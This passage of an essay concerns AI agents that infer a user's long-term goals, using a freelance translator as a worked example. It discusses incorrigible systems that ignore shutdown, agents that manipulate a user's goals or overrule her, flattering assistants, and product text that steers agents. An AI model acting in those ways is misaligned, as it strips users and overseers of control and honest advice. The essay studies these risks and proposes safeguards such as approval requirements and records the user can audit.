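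gain from deferring = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

The first term is the expected result if the person allows the action when it would help and stops it when it would do harm. The second is the best result the robot can expect if it decides alone, acting when the average outcome looks positive and doing nothing otherwise. The gain is never negative, and it is zero only when the robot is certain whether the action would help or harm.

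For Mara, U is what the contract is worth to her minus the 3 she would get from short jobs. So U is 7 if she is saving for a house, −13 if she wants to retrain and −3 if she wants an agency. The table compares the agent's original probabilities with its later ones.

| | At the start (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Later (0.95, 0.03, 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent decides alone | 3.00 (short jobs) | 9.20 (contract) |
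| Mara decides | 6.50 | 9.65 |
| Gain from letting her decide | 3.50 | 0.45 |
| How often she could choose wrongly before the gain disappeared | 44% | 6% |

If interrupting her counts as a loss of 0.5 on the same scale, the agent should ask at the start but later accept the contract without asking, because asking would then lose more than it gained. The agent defers because it expects to learn something from her decision. Once it has learned all it can about her goal, that reason disappears, and her objection may no longer change what it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, called this the problem of fully updated deference.

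The problem is worse if Mara sometimes makes mistakes, as the last row of the table shows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot needs to be more uncertain for deferring to be worthwhile when the person can choose wrongly. At the start, the agent would do better to let Mara decide even if she chose wrongly four times in ten. At a probability of 0.95, it would expect to do better by overruling her if she chose wrongly even 7% of the time, even if asking her had no downside.

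An assistant should behave this way in small matters. If the agent is 95% sure how Mara likes her invoices sorted, it should sort them without asking her. But the contract would bind her for two years, with a 3% chance of leaving her 13 points worse off than the short jobs would, and she would have had no say in it.

### When the agent is confident and wrong

The gain of 0.45 is correct only if the agent's probabilities are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a 2018 paper by Ryan Carey, gives examples of what can happen when they aren't. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original name for assistance games. In the examples, the designers have made a mistake in describing the rewards that a person might have. Under the system's faulty model, an instruction to shut down isn't evidence that stopping would be better, so the system has no reason to stop.

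Mara's agent could become overconfident by counting one answer more than once. If it counted a "no" to the contract question three times, it would give the house a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.76. It would then estimate the gain from letting her decide at 0.18 instead of the correct 1.73, so it would act without asking when it should ask.

The agent can reduce this risk by reserving some probability for goals that aren't on the list. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.05 to an unlisted goal that would make the contract worth −10, such as a year off to look after her father, and scales down the probabilities of the three listed goals. If short jobs are still worth 3, letting her decide is now worth 1.08, which is more than the 0.5 lost by interrupting her, so the agent asks. Reserving only about 0.004 would be enough to justify the interruption.

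But the probability reserved for an unlisted goal can shrink too. If each new observation is twice as likely under the listed goals as under the unlisted one, four observations reduce this reserve from 5% to about 0.3%, and the agent again acts without asking. Designers could set a minimum for the reserve, but they would then have to guess how bad the contract might be for someone whose goal nobody had thought of.

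A firmer safeguard is to require the agent to ask, however confident it is. For example, the software could hold every signature, payment or promise made in Mara's name until she approves it. This would work even if everything the agent believed about Mara were wrong. Carey similarly argued that a system should obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of it works correctly.

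Requiring the agent to ask does little harm compared with the mistakes it prevents. If the agent's 0.95 probability is accurate, asking lowers the expected result by only 0.05, because the interruption takes away 0.5 and the answer adds back 0.45. Even if the agent knew her goal for certain, asking would lower the result by only 0.5, while an unwanted contract could leave Mara worse off by 13.

The agent has to limit its approval requests to a few kinds of action. If Mara receives twenty requests a day, she will probably start approving them without reading them. She also won't always be available, so the agent needs a default that keeps her options open, such as asking the bank for another week. Approval requests also won't reveal whether the agent is steering her through small choices. If it lists only full-time jobs for three months, she may approve each one and never hear about the part-time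 work that would have suited her.

### When the agent can change the goal

An agent could also obey all of Mara's decisions while influencing the goals behind them. Suppose she wants to retrain, and the best the agent can do for her is find short jobs, worth 3. If it instead spends several months talking about houses until she wants one, it can find her the contract, which is worth 10 to someone saving for a house. If the agent's success depends on how well it serves the goal she ends up with, persuading her is the better strategy, even though the result is worth −10 by the goal she started with.

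In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, published in 2024, Micah Carroll and colleagues studied this problem in general. In their model, a person's reward function can change over time, and the AI's actions can affect how it changes. They argue that training methods that assume fixed preferences can reward an AI for influencing people, even if nobody intended that. They then compare eight definitions of what the AI should aim for. Four of the ideas behind these definitions show why the choice is hard:

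- **Serve the goal she ends up with.** The agent then has a reason to give her a goal that is easier to satisfy.
- **Serve the goal she started with.** Persuading her no longer pays, but the agent would also keep working towards retraining after she had given it up for good reasons of her own.
- **Serve the goals she would have had without the agent's influence.** This seems fair, but nobody can observe that other life. It would also discount a change of mind that came from useful information the agent gave her.
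- **Act only if every goal she might come to have would favour it over doing nothing.** This prevents harmful influence but also rules out most help. The agent couldn't find her the contract even if she had always wanted a house, because the contract would be bad for her if she later decided to retrain.

Carroll and colleagues found that all eight definitions either allow influence that people might not want or make the AI too cautious, and concluded that there may be no straightforward solution. A designer therefore can't solve the problem by choosing a better formula for the agent to maximise. It makes more sense to limit the kinds of influence the agent may use and keep a record of what it suggested. For example, the agent can tell Mara what a mortgage would cost if she asks, but it shouldn't choose which facts to mention based on which goal would be easiest to serve.

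Such influence doesn't have to be deliberate. Two experiments from 2026 tested what happens when an AI writes a person's goals, and whether people notice how much an AI has added to their goals.

### Goals in somebody else's words

For *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) recruited 470 US adults who hadn't made New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about their past year. Some then wrote three goals of their own. The others had to retype, word for word, three goals that GPT-5.2 had drafted from their writing, so that both groups did some typing. Two weeks later, 332 of them returned and reported what they had done.

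| | Goals people wrote | Goals the AI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| How well formed the goals were, rated by a model (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Sense of ownership (1 to 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Commitment (1 to 7) | 6.05 | 4.53 |
| "This goal reflects what I truly want" (1 to 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The AI's goals were better by the usual standards (specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date), and human raters agreed. People still felt less committed to them, remembered them less accurately and did less to achieve them. The loss of ownership was about 55% larger for people with little confidence in their own abilities than for people with a lot. Chi and colleagues think people with less confidence are also the most likely to ask an AI for help.

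Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to who wrote the goals. Their analysis partly supports this, since people's sense of ownership at the start accounted for about a third of the later difference in action. But some of the goals the AI wrote may have been wrong. The model had only what each person had written about the past year, in answer to prompts that avoided goals. People who wrote their own goals could draw on everything they knew about themselves. The lower rating for "what I truly want" fits either explanation.

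The experiment also relied on self-reported actions and tested only finished goals that nobody could edit. The model wrote new goals instead of identifying ones that people already had, so the experiment doesn't show that Mara would lose interest in a house if her agent correctly guessed that she was saving for one. Still, a gap of 26 percentage points is large enough that an agent should be careful about writing her goals for her.

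Chi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, having people write the first draft and the AI propose changes. They also suggest that the system ask, "Does this feel like your goal?" Mara's agent could show her the searches and savings that led it to infer that she wants a house, then leave the entry blank for her to fill in. If she writes "somewhere of my own, not necessarily a house", she has corrected the agent in words she is more likely to remember. Some people will find a blank entry difficult. Training such as DiscoverLLM's, which rewards a model for bringing out specific wishes, would encourage the agent to fill it in for them. The agent could instead offer a few prompts or contrasting examples, as long as she writes the final version.

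### Contributions that people don't notice

An AI can also shape a goal one detail at a time. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) introduces CoTrace, a program that measures this. CoTrace breaks the goals in a conversation into checkable requirements, such as a rest stop after lunch in a travel plan. It then traces who introduced each requirement and whether something the other party did prompted it.

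The researchers applied it to 638 conversations with chatbots about programming, data analysis, writing and planning. The AI accounted for only 11% to 26% of how goals were shaped. It rarely set the overall aim, but it contributed more to subgoals and most to individual requirements. Some of its influence was indirect. In a small sample of requirements that users had written under the AI's influence, 60% followed from something it had produced, such as a draft that made the user realise what else they wanted.

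An AI contributes more when the user is vague. In simulated collaborations, the assistant's share of new requirements rose from 31% to 70% when the simulated user was free to give only loose directions. People's long-term goals tend to be vaguer than their work tasks, so Mara's agent would have many chances to add details. Mara might say "a house, maybe" in March. By June, the agent's record could read "a three-bedroom house near the river within four years", and she might not remember which details came from her.

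In one study, ten people planned a trip with a language model, rated who had contributed what, and rated the contributions again after seeing CoTrace's analysis. Nine said the analysis helped them notice something they had missed. One participant agreed with the final plan but said, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions".

Kim and colleagues report that perceived contributions shifted by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale. That figure is for who carried out the work, and participants lowered the rating of their own share by 1.8 points. Their ratings of who had shaped the goals changed in both directions. On average, they gave themselves 0.2 points more credit and the AI 0.4 points less. The study therefore suggests that people misjudge an AI's part in their goals, but not that they generally underestimate it. The participants may also have moved their ratings towards the scores on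 the screen.

Mara's agent should therefore record who added each detail of a goal, not just who proposed the goal. If the house was her idea and the river was the agent's, she should be able to remove the river without seeming to abandon the house.

### What each kind of goal permits

Molinaro and colleagues argue that an inferred goal shouldn't automatically get the same status as an endorsed one. The difference should affect what the agent may do. For Mara, the rules might look like this:

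| What the agent wants to do | She hasn't confirmed the goal | She has endorsed the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Decide which jobs to list first | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| Change a plan, such as leaving out all part-time work | Show her the goal and ask | Go ahead, but show her the goal |
| Sign, spend, or make a promise to someone else | Get her approval | Get her approval, unless she has already authorised that kind of action |

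The duty to ask, in the last row, applies even to endorsed goals because people can agree about an aim and disagree about how to reach it. If Mara says "yes, I'm saving for a house", she hasn't agreed to work every weekday for two years. But the agent can accept any job shorter than a week at her normal rate if she has told it to, even without knowing her long-term goal.

The agent should also move a goal from the first column to the second only when Mara has knowingly confirmed it. Failing to object doesn't count as confirmation, and neither does accepting several jobs that would fit the goal. Otherwise the agent could start treating an inference as confirmed just because it had been in the record long enough.

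### Showing the goal when it matters

According to Mowshowitz, the revised Model Spec has several new pages on using context, such as a user's history. Under this guidance, GPT should adapt to what it knows without overgeneralising, overriding the details of a request or revealing private information. When possible, it should use the information silently or naturally. This is sensible for small preferences, since Mara doesn't need every message to mention that the agent remembers she prefers short emails.

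The agent should tell her when a long-term goal it has inferred changes what she gets. Molinaro and colleagues argue that when a goal materially changes the direction of a plan, the system should show how the goal and the plan are connected, and what assumptions it made, so that the person can correct them. The agent might write, "I left out part-time work because I think you're saving for a house. Should I put it back?" This takes her a few seconds to read. If the agent says nothing, she sees only full-time jobs and may conclude that there is no part-time work.

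The message should state specifically what the goal changed. "I've tailored these results to your goals" is too vague for her to correct. She also needs an easy way to see the results without the goal applied, since she may want to know what else is available without discussing her plans.

### Letting a goal expire

Molinaro and colleagues warn that even an accurate record can quickly become out of date, but that asking people to confirm every change would burden them. Giving each recorded goal an expiry date is a reasonable compromise. After that date, the agent keeps the goal but stops treating it as confirmed, and asks about it the next time the answer would affect a decision.

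Even a small chance that a person's plans have changed can make asking worthwhile. Suppose there is a 2% chance each month that Mara reconsiders her plans, and that if she does, the agent returns to its original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Today, letting her decide about the contract is worth 0.45, less than the 0.5 lost by interrupting her. After a month without new evidence, it is worth 0.53, so the agent should ask. An agent that allows for change therefore doesn't stay "fully updated" for long when evidence stops arriving. This only partly answers Yudkowsky's objection, because a steady supply of evidence for the house would keep the agent confident.

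The 2% is an invented figure. How long the agent should wait before checking a goal again depends on the goal. It might wait a year to check a plan to save for a house, while "take on more work this spring" should expire by summer. Events like a new baby, a lost client or a large withdrawal from her savings should prompt an earlier review. A striving such as making her family secure may not need an expiry date, but the projects that serve it do.

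### Protecting the record

A record of someone's long-term goals is also useful to other people. If the bank knew that Mara needed a deposit by next year, it could offer her a lower rate. If her clients knew she was retraining, they might start looking for another translator. Molinaro and colleagues say that not every goal should be visible to every collaborator, manager, organisation or AI system. An agent that writes to clients for Mara needs to know which hours she can work and the lowest rate she will accept, but not why she wants the work. It shouldn't tell the clients that lowest rate.

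Others may try to influence the agent without seeing the record. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, found that text a company writes about its own product can lead a proactive agent to promote it. The company doesn't need to know anything about the user, because the agent can use what it knows about them to make the product sound suitable. The experiments used only simulated users, so they don't show how often real people would be persuaded. But an agent that knows more about Mara's goals could make better arguments for somebody else's product.

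The agent should treat text from websites, emails and advertisements as information about the world, never as instructions about what Mara wants. Such text shouldn't be able to add a goal to her record, change one or mark one as endorsed. Before the agent recommends an option because it serves her goal, it should compare that option with alternatives by the same standard and tell her where the claims about the option came from.

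Mara should be able to read the whole record, correct or delete any entry, and see when and why each one changed. If the entry "wants a mortgage this year" appeared an hour after the agent read a mortgage broker's website, she could see that in the history and delete the entry before it affected her next contract.

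## Testing whether the inferred goals are right

Mara can read and correct her agent's record of her goals, but an entry she hasn't corrected may still be wrong. Testing how well the agent understands her requires another check, and there is no list of her true goals to compare the record with.

### Why there is no answer key

People can't report everything that motivates them. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) combined 56 samples, totaling 6,151 people, in which researchers had measured the same motives in two ways. Explicit measures are questionnaires that people answer about themselves. Implicit measures include stories that people write about pictures, which researchers score for themes such as achievement. The two kinds of measure hardly agreed, with an overall correlation of 0.13. For the need for power,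 the correlation was 0.04, too small to distinguish from zero. In *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments*, people's stated goals matched their questionnaire answers but not their stories.

So if Mara's stated goal fits her description of herself, that is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both come from the same self-image. The stories aren't a reliable check on her goal either, because they may measure motives poorly, and a strong need for achievement wouldn't show whether she wants a house or an agency.

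Goals also change, though not always. In *Patients' goals when initiating long-acting injectable buprenorphine treatment for opioid use disorder*, people mostly gave the same goals at each of up to five interviews. One person said every time that they wanted to travel and reconnect with family. But *Adapting to change* found that some people postponed or abandoned work and personal goals when the COVID-19 pandemic disrupted their lives. So if Mara names a different goal in autumn from the one the agent inferred in spring, that alone doesn't show the agent was wrong.

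What a person says about her past needs checking too. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose the better of two AI-written responses. In 200 trials, Wu then secretly showed them the response they had rejected, labelled as their choice, and asked why they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant praised the rejected response as "specific and accurate".

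If the agent wrongly told Mara, "You said in March that you wanted a house," she might sincerely give reasons for a choice she never made. People surely know their own plans better than they remember two unfamiliar texts, though, and participants in earlier research on moral attitudes noticed a third to a half of the swaps.

Without an answer key, a tester can use four standards:

| Standard | What would support "she is saving for a house" | What it can miss |
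|---|---|---|
| Her rating | She reads the entry and marks it accurate | Other goals she would have rated just as highly |
| Prediction of later choices | The agent forecasts which jobs she takes better than a rule that ignores her goal | Aims she holds but seldom acts on |
| Results in later tasks | The agent's first suggestions bring her closer to a deposit | Luck, and work that would have suited any goal |
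| Endorsement after time and reflection | A year later, knowing how things went, she says a house was what she wanted | Influence she never noticed |

### Ratings now and ratings later

Ratings are the easiest of these to collect, but they can be high for reasons other than accuracy. Participants rated about 80% of strivings accurate for each of the three versions of Tempo, even though the versions gave quite different descriptions. People may also give lower ratings to an assistant that stands by its findings.

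Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one language model four sets of instructions. They told the "objective" version to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, told two others to flatter the user, mildly or strongly, and gave the baseline no special instructions. All four scored 53% to 54% on a test of general knowledge. But when a user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the objective version finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6%, the mild flatterer 44.7% and the strong flatterer 8.7%.

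The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the four versions. Participants rated the objective version lower for respect and satisfaction than each of the others, with an average respect score of 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the strong flatterer. They also trusted it less than the baseline. In a second study, 198 people revised emails using the assistant's feedback, and the quality of the finished emails didn't differ detectably between versions.

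These ratings would be a poor way to choose between two agents, because they weren't higher for the version that kept its correct answers. If Mara denied wanting to retrain, an agent that dropped the idea at once might please her more than one that mentioned the courses she had looked up. But the results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy tests used factual questions, while the ratings came from discussions of opinion, such as whether to adopt a four-day working week. The objective version may also have sounded colder.

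A later rating can correct an early one when the person has learned something in between. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 200 people to shop with help from one of two chatbots. One had been trained on feedback given right after a conversation, and the other on feedback given after a simulated outcome. Participants rated the service immediately, and those who bought a product then learned whether it met their requirement.

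| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating at once (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret, measured by returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

The difference did not appear in the immediate ratings. However, the researchers had assigned each shopper a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, so they could tell clearly from the outcome that the advice was bad. By contrast, if Mara signs the two-year contract and is unhappy a year later, the agent may have misread her goal, or she may have wanted the house and disliked the bank.

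Time doesn't help if Mara never discovers the mistake. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed over 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated in *Who's in Charge?*. Conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs, judgements or actions got more approval than average. Approval was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, often with regret, but above average when they had come to believe something false. If an agent had talked Mara into wanting a house, she could likewise keep endorsing that goal. A tester therefore needs her own words from before the agent made any suggestions, as well as her verdict afterwards.

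### Predicting what she will choose

Predictions put the agent's understanding at risk without asking Mara to judge it. Suppose three clients are about to make her offers. The agent records how likely she is to accept each one, and she accepts only the first. The Brier score works here too, with 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a refusal:

| Offer | Forecast | Her choice | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
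| First | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Second | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The mean score is 0.54 ÷ 3 = 0.18. Guessing 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, so the agent did better. It was badly wrong about the second offer, but a forecaster who says 0.7 should be wrong three times in ten. If all three probabilities were exactly right, the expected mean score would be 0.15.

Three choices are still weak evidence. If Mara had chosen by coin toss, the forecasts would have scored 0.18 or better a quarter of the time. If she had taken the second offer instead of the first, the same forecasts would have scored 0.31, which is worse than guessing. Even if the agent's probabilities were right, it would need about twenty choices with forecasts like these before its expected lead over guessing was twice the standard error, a common rough threshold for taking a difference seriously.

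The agent must record its forecasts before she chooses, because a language model that has already read her refusal can't reliably estimate what it would have predicted. The tester should also decide in advance which choices will count, or the agent could leave out the ones it got wrong.

A subtler problem arises when an agent filters offers and passes on only those it expects her to accept. It will predict her choices very well, but nobody will find out whether she would have accepted the rest. The agent should therefore also pass on a random sample of the offers it would normally hide.

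An agent can predict Mara's choices well without knowing her goal. The rule "she takes whatever pays best" might predict most of them, so it is a fairer baseline than always guessing 0.5. The most useful choices for testing are those where the candidate goals lead to different forecasts. Using the figures from the weekday question, the chance that Mara accepts the two-year contract is 0.9 if she is saving for a house and 0.2 if she means to retrain. If she refuses, the squared error is 0.81 for the first goal and 0.04 for the second.

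This standard also favours learning a person's habits over learning their aims. An agent could correctly predict that someone would take every paid job without knowing that they wanted to finish a novel.

### Judging the agent by its results

Later tasks show whether the agent can use what it has learned. ATRBench, for example, scores agents only on whether they follow a person's standing rules while that person is offline. But an agent can succeed by luck, or understand the person well and still fail because it plans poorly.

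*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes with a benchmark called Ask2Decide. It has 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. An "operator", played by a person or a language model, knows facts that are missing from the agent's records. The agent can question the operator before submitting a plan, and can revise the plan up to twice if the operator rejects it.

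A program calculates how much each missing fact matters. For every possible plan, it works out how far the plan would fall short of the best one if the fact were true and if it were false, and takes the larger loss. The fact's regret is the smallest of these worst losses:

regret = minimum over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

If one plan is best for both possible goals, the regret is zero and the agent doesn't need to ask. The same reasoning applies to Mara's choice between the contract and short jobs. If the agent can't tell whether she wants a house or to retrain, short jobs are the safest option but could still lose her 7, so the regret is 7. If it can't tell whether she wants to retrain or build an agency, the regret is 0 because short jobs are better for both.

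In Ask2Decide, many of the facts that matter have a "twin" that sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. In one task, the first vehicle has to be back by 10:00 and the second by 10:40, but only the first deadline changes the routes. An agent that understands its decision should ask about the first vehicle more often than the second.

The four models that Tang and colleagues tested were not very good at this. Three of them learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of the twins before submitting a plan. The fourth asked almost no questions. The difference disappeared on 17 of the larger tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions and learned 37% of the important facts and 39% of the twins. When the models had to ask for the missing facts, 58% to 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all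 the facts from the start. So most of the failures came from missing information rather than poor planning.

Rejections then hid much of the difference between models. On a scale where 0 is a perfect plan and 1 an impossible one, the three models that asked questions started between 0.60 and 0.82 and finished between 0.42 and 0.45. Even the model that hardly asked improved from 0.98 to 0.62. Similarly, if Mara turns down four lists of jobs and likes the fifth, the agent may have found it by trial and error, so its first list is better evidence of what it knew about her.

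### What simulated principals leave out

Tang and colleagues also had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the tasks. After a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A language model not adjusted to behave like a person left it out only 7% of the time. The rule that operators should answer only specific questions may have made people less forthcoming, but the model had the same rules.

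Most tests of questioning agents so far have used simulated people, and this result suggests that they overlook how often real people refuse something without saying why. Mara is quite likely to reply "not this one" and leave the agent to guess whether the pay, the hours or the client put her off. An agent that has practised on simulated people who explain every refusal may learn to rely on explanations that it won't get from real people.

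Simulated users' errors go in both directions, so a tester can't correct a simulated score by subtracting a fixed amount. With the same planning agent, 48.5% of first plans were impossible with the unadjusted simulator and 32.9% with people. For final plans, the figures were 6.1% and 7.6%. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, gave too much information at the start and rated the agents too kindly. Agents also succeeded more often with them. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found that simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks and worse on hard ones. Changing the model that played the user changed success rates by up to 9 percentage points.

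Large differences are more trustworthy than small ones. Tang and colleagues built a second simulator from the human sessions, which left out the correcting fact 48% of the time. With either simulator, agents did far worse when they had to ask for the facts than when they received them. A gap of two or three points between two ways of asking might disappear with a different simulator.

Even a realistic simulator has a goal written into its instructions, so the tester can check the inferred goal against it. But writing the goal down removes the reasons why real people have no such answer to check against.

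### What a study over months would have to track

*Long-term Measurements* (August 2026) compares three ways to study how people interact with AI over time. Controlled trials randomly assign people to different versions of a system, so they can show what caused a change, but participants drop out and know researchers are recording them. The trials it describes lasted three to twelve weeks and studied topics such as loneliness and attachment. Field studies observe ordinary use but can't establish causes, and companies own most of the data. Simulations are cheap and expose nobody to harm, but they become less realistic the longer they run.

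A study of goal inference would need dates as well as transcripts. Ten questions about mortgages in one evening may come from a single translation job, while one a week for ten weeks suggests a plan. The study would also need a record of events outside the conversations, such as a lost client or an illness in the family, since these can change a person's goals without the agent's influence.

The paper recommends treating the AI as an intervention and measuring its effects on people with established questionnaires at regular intervals. To test goal inference, researchers could give half the participants an agent that infers their goals and the other half an otherwise identical agent that only carries out requests. They could then compare how far people got with goals they wrote down at the start, how their sense of purpose and confidence in their abilities changed, and how dependent on the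 agent they became. They should also check whether people's goals drifted towards the agent's suggestions, because progress would mean less if one group had ended up with easier goals.

If these things were estimated from conversations alone, people wouldn't have to fill in the questionnaires. But according to the paper, such estimates are only weak approximations, and people may not mention what they feel.

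### A protocol for one agent

A trial with hundreds of people can show whether a kind of agent works on average, but not whether Mara's agent understands Mara. With her consent, a tester could check that over about six months:

1. **Get her own account first.** Before she sees anything the agent has inferred, she writes down what she is working towards, including anything she is undecided about. A separate program stores the dated answer where the agent can't read it.
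2. **Mix in decoys.** She rates the agent's inferred goals alongside equally specific goals that would suit other freelance translators, without knowing which are which. If she accepts the decoys as readily, her ratings say little about the agent.
3. **Record forecasts.** Before each choice that could separate her possible goals, the agent and a simple rule based on pay each give a probability. The separate program keeps both, and she sees neither.
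4. **Let some offers through.** The agent passes on one in ten of the offers it would have hidden, chosen at random.
5. **Score first attempts.** The tester notes how well the agent's first suggestion suited her, and counts later corrections separately.
6. **Ask again after three months and six.** She writes a new account before seeing the old one, then compares them. For each difference, she says whether the earlier account was wrong, her plans have changed, or she isn't sure, and whether the agent had anything to do with it.
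7. **Set the consequences in advance.** If the agent's forecasts are no better than the simple rule's after at least twenty choices, it stops using inferred goals to filter her work and shows her everything until it has better evidence.
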